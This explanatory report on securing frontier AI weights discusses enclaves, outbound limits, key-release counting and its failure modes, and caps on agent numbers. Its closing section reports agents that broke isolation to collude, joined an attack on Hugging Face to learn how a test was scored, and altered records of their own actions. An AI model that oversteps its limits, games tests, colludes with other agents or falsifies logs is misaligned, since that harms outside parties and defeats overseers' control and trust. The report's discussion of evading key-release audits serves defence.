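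The draft expressly allows several enclaves at different facilities and doesn't limit their number, so a developer with ten could comply. It also sets no maximum for the replicas inside an enclave or the agents outside.

Cost may keep the number of enclaves down. Racks in an enclave need shielding so that nobody can pick up their radio emissions. Two people with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels must be present at all times, and anyone without that clearance needs an escort. Extra enclaves would also give more people access to the weights, which raises the risk from insiders.

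#### The outbound limit

Hardware has to enforce the outbound limit, so that it still holds if an attacker controls the software. The draft gives no figure for the limit and lists the right threshold as an open question. Each developer would choose its own limit, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The draft also notes that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

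Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce those outputs. In one, the protected model sends out only a high-level plan, and a weaker model outside carries out the experiment. If the plan takes 2,000 tokens and the full code and commands would have taken 200,000, sending only the plan reduces the traffic by 99%.

#### Training across sites

Nobody has worked out how to train one model at several sites under these rules. In ordinary distributed training, the sites exchange updates to all the weights every few seconds or minutes. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, one set of updates at 16 bits per number is about 1.34 TB. Sending it would take almost 13 days at 1.2 MB a second, the limit in the example with 30,000 agents.

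A single portable drive can hold 1.34 TB, so the difficulty is how often the sites need to exchange updates. A training run that updates its weights every 20 seconds makes 4,320 updates a day, but with one courier a day, the sites could combine their work only once.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under the draft, or may need very different methods. They also doubt whether any long-distance network link, even one with several encryption devices in a row, could withstand the most capable states.

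#### Who would check

Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or a site manager would certify each facility. An appendix includes the question of whether this kind of self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A government that wanted proof of compliance would probably need its own inspectors.

### RAND's design for serving a finished model

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) has a narrower aim. It describes purpose-built facilities that would run a trained model and protect it from the most advanced states.

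The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. The software has as few features as possible, and the builders would use mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as specified.

A data diode on the line that brings prompts in prevents anything from leaving through that line. Replies still have to leave the facility, so it also needs some control over its outgoing data.

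RAND says the design is unsuitable for general use because of its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would be a particular problem for a developer doing research. The facility would miss gains like those that better software brought to DeepSeek-V4-Pro within weeks of its release. In-house models also change often, and each new one might need fresh checks.

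### Counting machines by key release

Outsiders can't see how many machines hold readable weights. If the developer keeps all its weights encrypted and uses confidential computing, however, every machine has to ask for a key before it can run the model, and the developer can count the requests. The checks would go in this order:

1. List every stored copy of the weights, and encrypt any that aren't encrypted yet.
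2. Release decryption keys only to machines that prove what hardware and software they are running.
3. Count the releases, and record which machine received each key.
4. Wipe each machine that leaves service.
5. Compare the totals with the serving records.

Suppose a developer has 162 machines in groups of 18 and a new rule limits it to 90. A month later, its key service has released keys 640 times. Many of these releases went to machines that had restarted, and only 175 different machines received a key: the original 162 and 13 replacements for faulty ones. The developer has proof that it wiped 80 machines and that none of them received a key afterwards.

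machines that may hold readable weights = 175 − 80 = 95

The serving records list only 90 machines. The other five may be waiting for repair, or someone may be running the model without permission.

Each group of 18 machines holds one copy of the weights, so the 90 machines hold five copies. To show this count, the log also has to record which group each machine belongs to.

#### Copies missing from the list

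The rest of the process depends on the list of stored copies, because a thief can read an unencrypted copy without a key. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expects this to become less common. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat confidential computing.

A search of the drives for the file's digital fingerprint would miss a 4-bit or fine-tuned version, because any change to the file changes the fingerprint.

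#### Keys that go to the wrong machine

A machine's proof of what it is running relies on a secret signing key in its hardware. If that key leaks, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like an approved one.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that administrators at a cloud company can often duplicate the systems that run on it. A duplicate of the key service could give out keys without leaving a trace in the original's log.

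#### Misleading counts

NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* tells operators to record the release policy, the key storage settings and the audit arrangements for their key services. The audit log could supply the count.

Nvidia's software for confidential computing starts programs in protected virtual machines, and one server can run several. A count of virtual machines may therefore be higher than the number of servers. The count will be too low if a machine that has received a key passes the decrypted weights to another machine. The approved program has to prevent this, and in large groups that move experts between machines, each machine should have to get its own key.

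Whoever controls the log can change it. Thiergart and colleagues call for logs that reveal tampering. The developer could also send a copy of the log to an outside body every day.

#### Incomplete wiping

Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where it is, and the data stays on the drive until something overwrites it. Solid-state drives also have spare areas that ordinary software can't reach. If a broken server can't run the wiping program, staff have to remove and destroy its drives.

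If a drive has only ever held encrypted weights, destroying the key is enough to make that copy unusable. This works only if no other copy uses the same key, because otherwise the key has to stay in use.

#### Totals that agree but are wrong

If the same administrators keep the key log and the serving records, they can make the two match. An inspector could instead examine randomly chosen machines. If five of the 175 machines are running the model secretly, checking 20 gives a 46% chance of finding at least one of them. This check would miss machines in a building the inspector doesn't know about, or a stolen copy on someone else's hardware. Reports from employees might be the only way to find out about either.

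Reliable key release may also lead developers to put their weights in more places. NVIDIA promotes its system as a way for developers to run their models in customers' data centres without losing control of the weights. A developer that trusts the system might add dozens of sites it would otherwise have avoided.

### What concentration costs

Keeping the weights at fewer sites makes outages more serious. Suppose each site is down 1% of the time. With one site, every agent stops for about 88 hours a year. With two sites that fail independently, each able to do all the work, the agents stop for less than an hour a year, but the second site adds a full set of replicas.

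IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, warns that states such as China and Russia may want to disable AI systems as well as steal from them. If all the replicas and backups are at one site, a single attack or fire could destroy the model permanently. An encrypted backup at a second site, with its key at a third, would prevent this and add little risk of theft.

The developer also has to find enough capacity in one place. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes shortages of power, permits and components in the United States, and connecting a site to the grid can take years. Finding capacity for in-house agents is easier, since the 162 machines in the worked count would need only about 2 MW at roughly 10 kW each.

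Security rules also slow research. If testing and signing each change to the protected model takes a day, a researcher who used to try five changes in an afternoon now needs a working week. The rules slow agents even more, since they could have tried many more changes in an afternoon.

Some critics think the total cost would be prohibitive. They argue that a developer would have to build new infrastructure to confine its weights to servers that could withstand an attack by a state, and that this would halt its frontier training for months, if not years. They also point out that a company with a public service needs its weights in many data centres with internet connections, and that it would lose nearly all its income if it closed the service.

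People who design such facilities reply that most of the delay comes from starting late. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to prepare buildings and hardware now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could switch to the highest level of security within six months of deciding to. RAND says developers could already use proven technology to build the serving facilities it describes.

These replies answer only part of the objection. RAND's facilities run finished models, so they wouldn't keep training going. The Task Force's six-month goal is untested, and its draft leaves open how training across sites would work and whether suitable chips will be available in time.

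The argument about income is weaker for a model that a developer uses only in-house. The developer could keep its strongest model in an enclave and sell older ones from ordinary data centres. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI research becomes automated, more of a frontier model's value will come from work inside the company than from customers. But a developer under commercial pressure may still want to release its best model, and it would need copies in less secure places to do so.

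### Capping agents to prevent unauthorised actions

Another reason to cap the number of agents, unrelated to weight theft, is that agents can do things nobody authorised, and the harm may grow with their number.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of these then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

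The number of agents mattered because together they achieved things none could have done alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

A cap on weight copies would not have prevented the attack. In the worked count, a single 18-machine replica has room for 2,016 long sequences, so all 1,200 agents could have run on one copy of the weights. Stopping the agents would have ended the attack even if every copy had stayed loaded.

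It is less clear how low a cap on agents would have to be. More than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message, so even a few hundred agents might be enough for this kind of cooperation. Stronger isolation between agents would address the problem more directly. A developer could also meet a cap yet increase the risk by giving the remaining agents wider permissions or letting them run longer.

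The clearest benefit of a cap may be that people can check more of what the agents do. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

Anyone enforcing a cap should also count agents using systems that the agents can't change, such as the service that issues their credentials. Some agents have looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications.
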